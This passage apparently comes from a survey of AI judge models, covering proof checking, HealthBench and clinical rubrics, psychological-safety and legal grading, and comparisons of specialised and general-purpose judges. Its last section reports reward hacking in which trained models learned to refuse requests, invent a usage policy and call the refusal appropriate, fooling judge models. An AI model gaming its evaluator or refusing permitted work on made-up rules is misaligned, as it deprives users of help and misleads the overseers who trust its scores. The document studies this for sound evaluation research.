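
Barkallah and colleagues propose keeping proofs in ordinary language but giving them the structure of a formal proof. A language model rewrites each proof as a set of modules. Each module states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, and names any other modules it relies on. No module may depend on itself through a chain of others, which rules out circular arguments.

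The same model then checks each module separately. It assumes the conclusions of any earlier modules used in that module, but must check that the conditions for using them are met. A final step combines the reported faults into a verdict and can ignore minor ones if the user wants. The researchers usually repeat the whole process several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one olympiad solution, an early step proved that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. A judge can easily miss this kind of error in a long proof. In the rewritten version, the earlier conclusion appears beside the argument that misuses it, and the judge caught the error.

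With GPT-5.4 mini, pseudo-formalisation and an ordinary prompt each found about 90% of the faulty steps in the olympiad-level proofs of *Hard2Verify* after eight runs, but pseudo-formalisation wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. Judging the whole rewritten proof at once also beat the ordinary prompt, so part of the benefit comes from the rewriting.

A harder test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed a mistake, with 109 known errors in total. Pseudo-formalisation found more of these errors than the ordinary prompt and raised fewer false alarms. But both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs, and both flagged several places per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be real mistakes that the authors had not disclosed. Judges also received credit for naming the right theorem or lemma, even if their objection to it was wrong.

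A third test required the judge to give the right reason as well as the right verdict. It used 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, a single run of pseudo-formalisation found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the ordinary prompt. About three-quarters of the faults each method reported were real. The difference between the methods is about three errors, so the result is encouraging but uncertain.

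Pseudo-formalisation can also mistranslate a proof, by repairing a flaw or introducing one. In an optional step, the model compares the original and rewritten proofs and corrects any differences. Unlike Lean, the method relies on a language model to check each argument, so a proof that passes may still be wrong.

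## Judges built on expert criteria in medicine, psychology and law

A program can count words or check a formal proof, but it can't decide whether a reply to a parent is medically safe or whether a court's reasoning is sound. Professionals make these decisions using knowledge they rarely write down in full. Developers can give a judge model some of this knowledge by having professionals write criteria for each case, adding cases that professionals have scored to the prompt, training the model on their verdicts, or retrieving the guidelines they use.

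### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, each with its own rubric written by physicians. Every criterion describes something an answer might contain and is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

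A model, normally GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is

score = (total points of the criteria met) / (total of all the positive points).

Suppose a user with a cold asks for advice, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | 7 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor's attention | 5 | Not met | Met |
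| Asks how long the symptoms have lasted | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends more than the maximum dose of a painkiller | −8 | Not met | Met |

Answer A scores 7/15, or 0.47. Answer B could poison the user, yet it also scores 0.47, from (7 + 5 + 3 − 8)/15. An evaluator should therefore report scores on the negative criteria separately, as well as the total.

Agnoli and colleagues checked the grader, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other, so it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

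They then used it to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 of the HealthBench questions, which gave the grader 41,180 criteria to apply, too many to grade by hand. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Of the overviews for which the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% contained it. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it, so a grounding judge could not have replaced the physicians' criteria.

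About 70% of the criteria reward content, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, measured this effect after fine-tuning Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on medical questions. Its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, with Gemma-4-31B as the grader. The length-adjusted score rose from 35.7% to 40.3%, less than half as much.

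Writing a rubric for every case takes a lot of clinicians' time. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a model can write them instead, by comparing how different rubrics rank the same clinical notes. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, median agreement between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.47 to 0.57 in the first four experiments, compared with 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's rubric and a model's. In the last three experiments, clinician-model agreement was 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians. The gap closed partly because the clinicians agreed less with each other, as the notes had improved and were harder to rank.

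### Training a judge on a panel's scores

A rubric still leaves room for interpretation. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected from earlier studies 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by clinicians and AI models. They gave general-purpose models the published rubrics and compared the models' scores with the physicians'. Two scores counted as agreeing if they differed by no more than one point on a five-point scale, or by no more than 10% of the maximum score on other scales.

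| What the physicians scored | Physicians with each other | Best general-purpose judge |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

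The best judge came close to the physicians on most tasks, but an operator would have to know in advance which judge to choose. On the 19-point rubric, GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 30% of the time and Claude 28%. A fixed correction would not help, because the models were not consistently strict or lenient. Claude scored the difficult published cases 17 percentage points lower than the physicians did and the emergency cases 4 points higher.

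Buckley and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on between 2 and 46 cases per task, producing a judge called PrecepTron. On the published cases, agreement rose from 82% to 92%, the same as the agreement between physicians. On the 19-point rubric, agreement rose from 46% to 61% after training on 93 scored answers to two cases. PrecepTron needs only one 80-gigabyte graphics card, so a hospital can run it without sending patient data elsewhere.

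Most answers in these studies had high scores, so a model could learn to score everything high. The researchers therefore repeated examples with the rarer low and middle scores in the training data. Without this step, accuracy on consultation notes hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

Putting scored examples in the prompt was much less reliable than training on them. Adding five examples lowered the original Qwen model's agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, although it helped on some other tasks. A program that searched for better prompts lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%.

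A judge trained this way reproduces one panel's standards, including any faults in its rubric. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of each published case, its list of ten possible diagnoses still included the right one in 42% of cases. A rubric that gives full credit for listing the right diagnosis therefore rewards good guesses as well as careful diagnosis.

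### Retrieving medical documents for each step

Med-PRM is a process reward model for medicine. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built it because step labels derived from sampled continuations can undervalue sound early steps, as they do in mathematics.

To create better labels for training a judge, Yun and colleagues had a model write 16 solutions to each medical exam question and retrieved relevant passages from clinical guidelines and medical literature. A larger model then used the question, the correct answer and the passages to label each step of each solution as correct or incorrect. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these labels to produce the judge, which receives the passages but not the correct answer. It gives each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step.

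In one example, a woman has double vision, weight loss and an enlarged thyroid. The solution correctly identifies thyroid disease as a possible cause, but then wrongly attributes her eye symptoms to overactive nerves. According to a retrieved passage, double vision occurs only when the patient has Graves' disease, in which the immune system also attacks the tissue around the eyes. Given this passage, the labelling model marked the early steps correct and the later ones incorrect, in agreement with the medical experts. Labelling based on sampled continuations gave the two correct opening steps scores no higher than 0.125.

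Experts also labelled 180 steps from solutions to six questions. On the three harder questions, the new method had a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' labels, compared with at most 0.34 for sampled continuations. Six questions is a small sample, and the labelling model had access to the correct answers.

Across seven medical benchmarks, Med-PRM chose correct answers more often on average than a version built the same way but without retrieval. The headline gain of up to 13.5 percentage points is instead measured against a base model with no judge, and much of it comes from generating many solutions. On the MedQA exam questions, for example, the medical model Meerkat-8B was right 66.7% of the time on average. A majority vote over 64 solutions raised this to 76.0%, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised it to 80.4%, so the judge contributed about 4 of the 14 points gained.

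Retrieval could also mislead the judge. At test time, the search query is the question plus one randomly chosen solution, so if that solution has the wrong diagnosis, the search may return passages about the wrong disease.

*FaithMed* (2026) gives its judge clinicians' criteria that depend on what each step does. The judge assesses how the opening step frames the question and how later steps search for evidence, appraise it and apply it to the patient.

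### Correcting judges with a psychologist's ratings

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) built a judge for the psychological safety of chatbots. They used 3,000 chatbot messages from 20 scripted scenarios, in which a user might disclose a crisis or become dependent on the chatbot. The judge scores each message from 0 to 5 on six measures, such as empathy and crisis handling, and flags whether the user is in crisis.

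gpt-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash first scored all the messages. Their scores agreed well on whether there was a crisis but much less on empathy, which the rubric defines as responding to what the user needs, not as maximum warmth. In the most alarming case, a user was holding blades and the chatbot replied kindly without seeking urgent help. Gemini gave the reply 5 for both empathy and crisis handling, while the psychologist gave it 0 for empathy.

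The psychologist, who had helped design the test, rated 201 messages but did not correct the training examples one by one. Keeman and Keeman used the ratings to decide how much to trust each model on each measure. For empathy, they gave Claude a weight of 0.60, GPT 0.25 and Gemini 0.15. If the three models score a message 2, 4 and 5 respectively, the corrected score is

0.60 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 2.95,

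compared with 3.67 for a simple average. On advice and on keeping proper boundaries with the user, they made the target stricter than the psychologist, who acknowledged being lenient about medical advice, for example.

They then fine-tuned Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a powerful personal computer, on about 2,800 examples with corrected scores. An early version did badly because they had tripled every example of a failing message. Most of those failures concerned advice or boundaries, so the model learned to fail messages indiscriminately on those measures. Repeating only the rarer kinds of failure mostly fixed this.

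The table shows agreement with the corrected scores. The figures are intraclass correlations, where 1 means identical scores, except in the last row and for the crisis flag, which uses kappa.

| Measure | Gemma before training | aipsy-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Crisis flag | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Empathy | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Crisis handling | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Boundaries | 0.78 | 0.74 |
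| Advice | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Share of failing messages found | 22% | 49% |

The judge flagged 92% of the crises in the corrected data. It missed half of the failing messages, but about 80% of those misses involved boundaries and only 10% involved crisis handling.

These results are weak evidence that the judge agrees with psychologists. The test covers all 3,000 messages, and the researchers had probably used most of them for training. The corrected scores blend three models' scores, so they retain any mistake the three share. Even the strictest model gave the reply to the user with the blades a 4 for empathy, so no weighting of the three scores can produce the psychologist's 0. The psychologist flagged only about 12 crises among the 173 messages used for comparison. Keeman and Keeman describe the judge as a screening tool whose output people should review, and are preparing a study with several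 raters.

### Grading a legal judgment

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, sit an exam in which they write a judgment on a set of facts. The pass mark is 50 out of 100. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models each write a judgment on the same case. The official examining committee graded the judgments, as did GPT-4o, which was given the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis.

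| Judgment written by | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions (out of 30), committee | Use of legal provisions (out of 30), GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik-11B-v2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three judgments comfortably and scored them almost equally, although the committee considered Bielik's far worse than the others. The largest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, for which GPT-4o gave each judgment almost full marks, while the committee found irrelevant and even non-existent provisions in them. The two graders were much closer on language, which counts for only 10 points. The judgments looked professional at first glance, even to the committee, so GPT-4o may have rewarded their appearance.

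The study covers only three judgments on one case, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the results are weak evidence of how often current judges would fail in this way. They do show that a correct reference is not always enough. A judge could compare answers to Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions with a known result, but here it had to assess whether several pages of argument applied the right provisions to the facts. Looking up every cited provision in the statute would at least catch the invented ones.

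### Missing knowledge or disagreement between experts

A judge model's verdict may differ from a professional's because the model lacks knowledge or because professionals disagree about the case. A guideline or more training can supply missing knowledge, but no single verdict can match those of two experts who contradict each other.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Nearly all the cases had two graders, so even an ideal judge would match a randomly chosen grader only about 89% of the time.

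Differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant details or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. The rate was nearly the same, at 13.4%, where the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Adding the missing details to a test case may therefore make its labels more reliable, but missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

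The choice of expert can change a judge's apparent accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time. Agreement was 89% for checking facts in summaries of hospital stays but 73% for mental health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, but the clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.47).

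A judge can also do well on average but apply one criterion badly. Keeman and Keeman cite a study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. The best judge had an overall kappa of 0.75, but the same method reached only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusions. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a judge with physicians on each criterion separately.

Comparing the judge with experts who agree with each other helps separate the judge's errors from disagreement among experts. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B on 576 pairs of medical answers for which every clinician had the same overall preference. Its kappa with them was 0.58, so it made mistakes that disagreement between clinicians can't easily explain. On which answer was safer, its kappa with the clinicians was only 0.31, the same as their kappa with each other. A better-informed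 judge might match clinicians' overall preferences more closely, but improving agreement on safety probably requires clinicians to agree on what counts as safe.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compares nine models with a panel of ten physicians on 3,800 sets of answers. The strongest models came close to the physicians' level of agreement. However, the models rarely abstained from scoring, so an operator would need another way to identify doubtful verdicts for a physician to review.

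## Specialised judges compared with general-purpose models

Kong and colleagues' trained proof verifier beat GPT-5.5-xhigh, but it used eight passes and may have had a reference solution. Comparing the verifier with its own base model shows the effect of training more clearly. With a single pass, the trained model scored almost 18 points higher than the base model, and the other seven passes added three more points.

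### What a fair comparison holds equal

To measure the effect of training, an evaluator should compare the judge with the model it was built from, using the same prompt, supplied information and number of calls. An operator choosing a judge should instead compare candidates in their best configurations at the same total cost. A small model may gain 20 points from training and still score below a general-purpose model that costs no more to run.

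Model size is easy to check, but the age of the base model also affects the comparison. A specialised judge built on a small model may beat a large general-purpose model released a year earlier, even if its specialised training contributed little.

The general-purpose model also needs a good prompt. Giving GPT-4o the criteria that BiasGuard had learned closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the two models. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a simple grader with a rubric matched or outperformed more complex methods in several domains. If a comparison leaves out this simple grader, it may credit a complex method with an advantage that the rubric alone would have given.

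Supplied information includes references, retrieved passages and code output. Labelled examples also count, because a developer can put some of them in a general-purpose model's prompt.

Repeated calls can make a small model look better than a large one. With the 12-call prompt ensemble, a 35-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-5.2 on one set of olympiad proofs, but GPT-5.2 might also have improved with 12 calls. The number of calls is a rough measure of computation, because one call may produce ten times as much text as another.

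Comparisons should also use the same measure for both kinds of judge, and it should correct for chance agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity*. They warn that plain agreement, the usual measure, overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad.

### An advantage with several causes

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write out a whole panel discussion before giving a verdict. To create the training data, they had several strong models compare pairs of chatbot answers, discuss their disagreements and settle on a verdict. They kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human label.

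In one example, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours. Both answers being judged are 16 hours. One panel member prefers the clearer answer. Another points out that the shirts dry at the same time, so both answers are wrong. The first becomes less confident but does not change the verdict, and a final judge declares a tie. After training, JudgePanel writes all the speakers' parts in one response.

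The table shows how often some of the judges chose the better answer. The last row shows a version trained further on 200 to 500 labelled examples per benchmark, taken from related datasets.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general-purpose | 63.1% | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, general-purpose | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B, trained judge | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
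| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, trained judge | 56.5% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| JudgePanel | 74.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% |
| JudgePanel with extra examples | 77.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

None of the eight earlier trained judges in the study beat DeepSeek-R1-70B on JudgeBench or RM-Bench, and only three beat it on RewardBench, each by less than a point. The ranking depends on the measure. When a verdict counted only if it was right in both answer orders, Skywork-Critic overtook DeepSeek-R1 on JudgeBench, 54.7% to 53.0%.

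JudgePanel has a large lead for a model of its size, but the lead has several possible causes. The extra examples account for 3.5 points on JudgeBench, and the general-purpose models had nothing comparable. The main comparison also leaves out the untrained Qwen3-14B, so it does not show how much of the remaining lead comes from a newer base model. JudgePanel needs only one call, but that call has to produce an entire discussion.

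### General and fine-tuned judges on eight tasks

Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 general-purpose models and five fine-tuned ones in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (March 2026). Six of their eight tasks were to detect undesired content: harmful behaviour, illegal activity, personal information, malicious code or phishing, successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), and text that could damage a brand's reputation. The other two were to decide whether two statements meant the same thing and whether an answer was true according to a reference.

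The best general-purpose judge, GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 0.96 with a prompt that included detailed criteria and worked examples. The baseline for the fine-tuned models was the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B with a short prompt. All five fine-tuned models had a lower average F1 than this baseline, but their results varied by task.

- Granite 3 Guardian did best of the five. It beat the baseline on four of the six undesired-content tasks, which are close to what its developers trained it to detect.
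- Llama Guard 3 followed the custom criteria in part but did poorly on brand harm, which is far from its usual harm categories.
- The two ShieldGemma models were close to random guessing.
- Prometheus 2, which its developers trained to apply any criteria a user supplies, beat the baseline only at detecting personal information.

The comparison somewhat favoured the baseline. Biskupski and Kleber had already tried the general-purpose models on part of the same data and kept only Qwen2.5 7B among those with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They did not select the fine-tuned models this way. Prometheus 2 also had to give yes-or-no verdicts, a format it had not been trained on, and it may have needed reference answers that it did not receive.

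The eight datasets contain only 534 items, including 75 for brand harm and 34 for jailbreaks. One person labelled all of them, so the scores measure agreement with that person. The models are also old, and the study includes no guard trained to read a policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The results are good evidence that the older guards transferred badly to new criteria, but weak evidence about current guards.

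A safety judge must be able to process harmful material, and some general-purpose models could not do so reliably. Content filters blocked so many of the harmful examples that the researchers had to drop o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge such material.

When a model was called again to review its own first verdict, accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

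### How fine-tuned judges age

A fine-tuned judge learns from answers by the models available during its training, and later models may make subtler mistakes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this by dividing models into a weaker and a stronger group. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%.

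The judge received two answers by the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to choose the right one in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers trained three models as judges on 70,000 pairs, with GPT-4o supplying example explanations. The table gives results for direct preference optimisation, which makes explanations leading to the right verdict more likely than those leading to the wrong one. All figures are for stronger models' answers to questions not in the training data.

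| Base model | No training | Trained on weaker models' answers | Then trained further on stronger models' answers | Trained from scratch on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The judges trained on weaker models' answers scored 1.6 to 5.5 points lower on stronger models' answers than on the weaker models' answers. The untrained models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower, so the drop probably occurred because the stronger models' answers were harder to judge, rather than because the trained judges had aged.

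Judges trained from scratch on answers from newer, stronger models scored 4.3 to 7.0 points higher on such answers than judges trained on answers from older, weaker models. On the weaker models' answers, the two kinds of judge differed by at most 2.3 points, so the newer training data helped mainly with judging newer models' answers.

Continued training takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but it restored little accuracy, adding 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and none for Ministral. In Singh and colleagues' results, retraining from scratch still left all three judges about four points more accurate than continued training did, although they write that its benefit largely disappears after continued training. The continued training went through the new data once rather than three times, as in training from scratch, so a longer run might have restored more.

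Unfamiliar questions caused a larger drop. The Mistral judge trained on stronger models' answers scored 79.1% on new answers to questions from its training data and 69.7% on new answers to other questions. Ministral's scores were 64.7% and 59.2%. A test that reuses training questions can therefore make a judge look much better than it will be in use. This is one reason to be cautious about the proof verifier's lead over GPT-5.5-xhigh.

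Both effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Judges there lost about one point when they moved to stronger models' answers and about three when they moved to unseen questions.

Judges trained on weaker models' answers still beat their untrained base models by 6 to 27 points when judging stronger models' answers. The study's "older" and "newer" models differ more in strength than in age. One of the "older" models, Ministral 8B, came out a month after two of the "newer" ones. The gap between the two groups is probably smaller than the gap between a 2024 model and a current frontier model, so a judge left unchanged for two years could lose more than the judges in the study did.

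### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, Huang and other researchers found that fine-tuned judges could perform well in particular settings but were not general substitutes for GPT-4, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) recounts. Nasrabadi (2024) summarises the reasons in *JurEE not Judges*. Judges trained to compare pairs of answers often could not score single answers. Worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning helped fine-tuned judges little and sometimes made them worse, because they had lost some of their general ability to follow instructions.

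Nasrabadi responded by specialising further. JurEE is a set of small encoders, models that process a whole text at once and return probabilities instead of generating text. Each covers one risk to a bank's chatbot, such as an attempted attack or a customer who may be vulnerable. Nasrabadi reports that JurEE was more accurate, faster and cheaper than GPT models used as judges. However, JurEE was trained on a mixture of internal, public and synthetic data similar to the test data, while the GPT models were given only a prompt.

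Training methods have since improved. Many developers now use reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts instead of only training the judge to imitate examples, and some guards learn to apply policies they have not seen before. *FairJudge* (2026) describes judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters that did well on three benchmarks. Its developers argue that size alone cannot explain the gains. General-purpose models have also improved, so the standard specialised judges have to beat keeps rising.

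The table gives one of the better-supported comparisons for each concern. The measures differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Concern | Tested by | Specialised judge | General-purpose model | What was unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, 46.3% | gpt-oss-120b, 32.5% | Little, but OpenAI built both the models and the test |
| Social bias | Fan and colleagues | BiasGuard, 75.7% | GPT-4o with the criteria, 74.0% | Two of the five datasets also supplied BiasGuard's training examples |
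| Grounding | Do Rosario and Atef | Jev, 73.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 73.8% | Price: $48 against $8,930 per million claims |
| Facts in research reports | Huang and colleagues | DeepFact-Eval, 83.4% | GPT-Researcher, 69.1% | DeepFact-Eval cost six times as much, and its verdicts influenced the labels |
| Steps in mathematical solutions | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K, 83.0% | Qwen3-4B, 74.3% | Only the training, but the lead may not extend to harder mathematics |
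| Complete proofs | Kong and colleagues | Trained verifier, 82.1% | GPT-5.5-xhigh, 70.6% | Eight passes, familiar problems and perhaps a reference solution |
| Competition programs | Deng and colleagues | Arbiter, 87.4% | Claude Opus 4.8, 86.1% | Arbiter could run code; Claude is much larger |
| Difficult diagnoses | Buckley and colleagues | PrecepTron, 92% | GPT-5, 87% | PrecepTron had trained on scores from the same group of physicians |

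Training added about 9 and 14 points in the two rows where the specialised judge and the general-purpose model have the same size and base model. Against much larger models, the specialised judges either roughly tied or had some other advantage.

The studies of political bias and law discussed earlier used general-purpose judges, so they don't show how specialised judges compare. Few medical studies make this comparison either. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 studies used judges with no medical specialisation, and 27 used only GPT models. It warns that a GPT judge may approve errors in GPT-written clinical text because both models have the same gaps in knowledge. Using different model families for writing and judging makes this less likely, whether or not the judge has had medical training.

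### Speed, control and upkeep

When two judges are equally accurate, the choice between them may depend on practical differences such as speed. Small judges are often fast. On one consumer graphics card, the 8-billion-parameter *FairJudge* model took 16 minutes and 52 seconds to judge 1,000 items with written reasons, or about one second each. Small grounding checkers that write no reasons are faster still. But a smaller model can be slower if it writes more. AdaGuard, choosing when to reason, took almost twice as long as the larger Gemma model it tied with.

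A judge that runs on an operator's own machines keeps private data there and does not depend on an outside company's prices or content filters. Nasrabadi reports that some teams spent more on calls to safety judges than on answering users. The benefits of running a judge locally come from open weights rather than specialisation, so an operator with large enough hardware can also get them from a general-purpose open-weight model.

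With open weights, an operator can also keep the judge fixed. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are flawed, and a hosted judge catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. It flags 12.5% of all answers. If the provider then replaces it with a model that catches 90% and wrongly rejects 8%, the flagged share rises to 16.2%, although the chatbot has not changed. An operator who has to change judges should run the old and new ones on the same answers to measure this shift.

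A fixed model can still give different verdicts from run to run. Biskupski and Kleber repeated their tests five times at the least random setting, and agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for each of the 12 general-purpose judges they selected for this test. Smaller models tended to be more consistent than larger ones. A judge that accepts everything would be perfectly stable, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* points out that stable scores do not show that a judge agrees with people.

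Upkeep is the main drawback of a specialised judge. Its operator has to collect labels for new kinds of answers, retrain the judge and test it again. At the prices Do Rosario and Atef measured for Jev and Astra, a specialised judge that cost $20,000 to build would pay for itself after about 2.3 million checks. If it needed a similar investment every six months, a service that ran fewer checks than that in each six-month period would spend less with the general-purpose model. A general-purpose judge also needs some upkeep, because a prompt tuned for one model may work less well on its successor.

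### Why the training judge should not measure the result

When a judge supplies the reward in training, the trained model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including answers the judge overrates.

Suppose every answer has a true quality of 5, but the judge gives 7 to any answer in a confident style. Before training, 10% of the answers have that style, so the average score is 5.2. Training raises the share to 90% and the average score to 6.8. If the same judge measures the result, the developer sees a gain of 1.6 points, although the answers are no better. A judge without this flaw would give an average of 5 both times.

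Liu, Yu and colleagues observed this effect with real models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before scoring. They then used these judges to train other models. When the judge did not reason, its scores for the model being trained kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores began to fall.

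After fine-tuning, the judges that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than the other judges did, yet the models trained with the reasoning judges earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b too. An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted this. Reasoning also required a lot of compute, with the judges running on 32 GPUs, as many as were used to train the model.

Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the trained model's ability separately from the quality of the feedback. Phan and colleagues took a similar precaution by using Gemini to define balanced political writing and GPT-5.5 to judge the final results. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training AI agents that use tools, provides a small classifier for rewards during training, while its full judge is meant mainly for evaluation on separate tasks. If a developer uses the full judge for rewards, the system can randomly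 vary the judge's prompt so that the agent cannot adapt to one wording.

However, a separate judge may share the training judge's weakness. When Liu and colleagues read the answers that gpt-oss-120b had scored highly, they found that the trained models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. In a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, a small Llama model using the trick beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Developers should therefore have people read a sample of the highest-scoring answers, even when a second judge approves of them.
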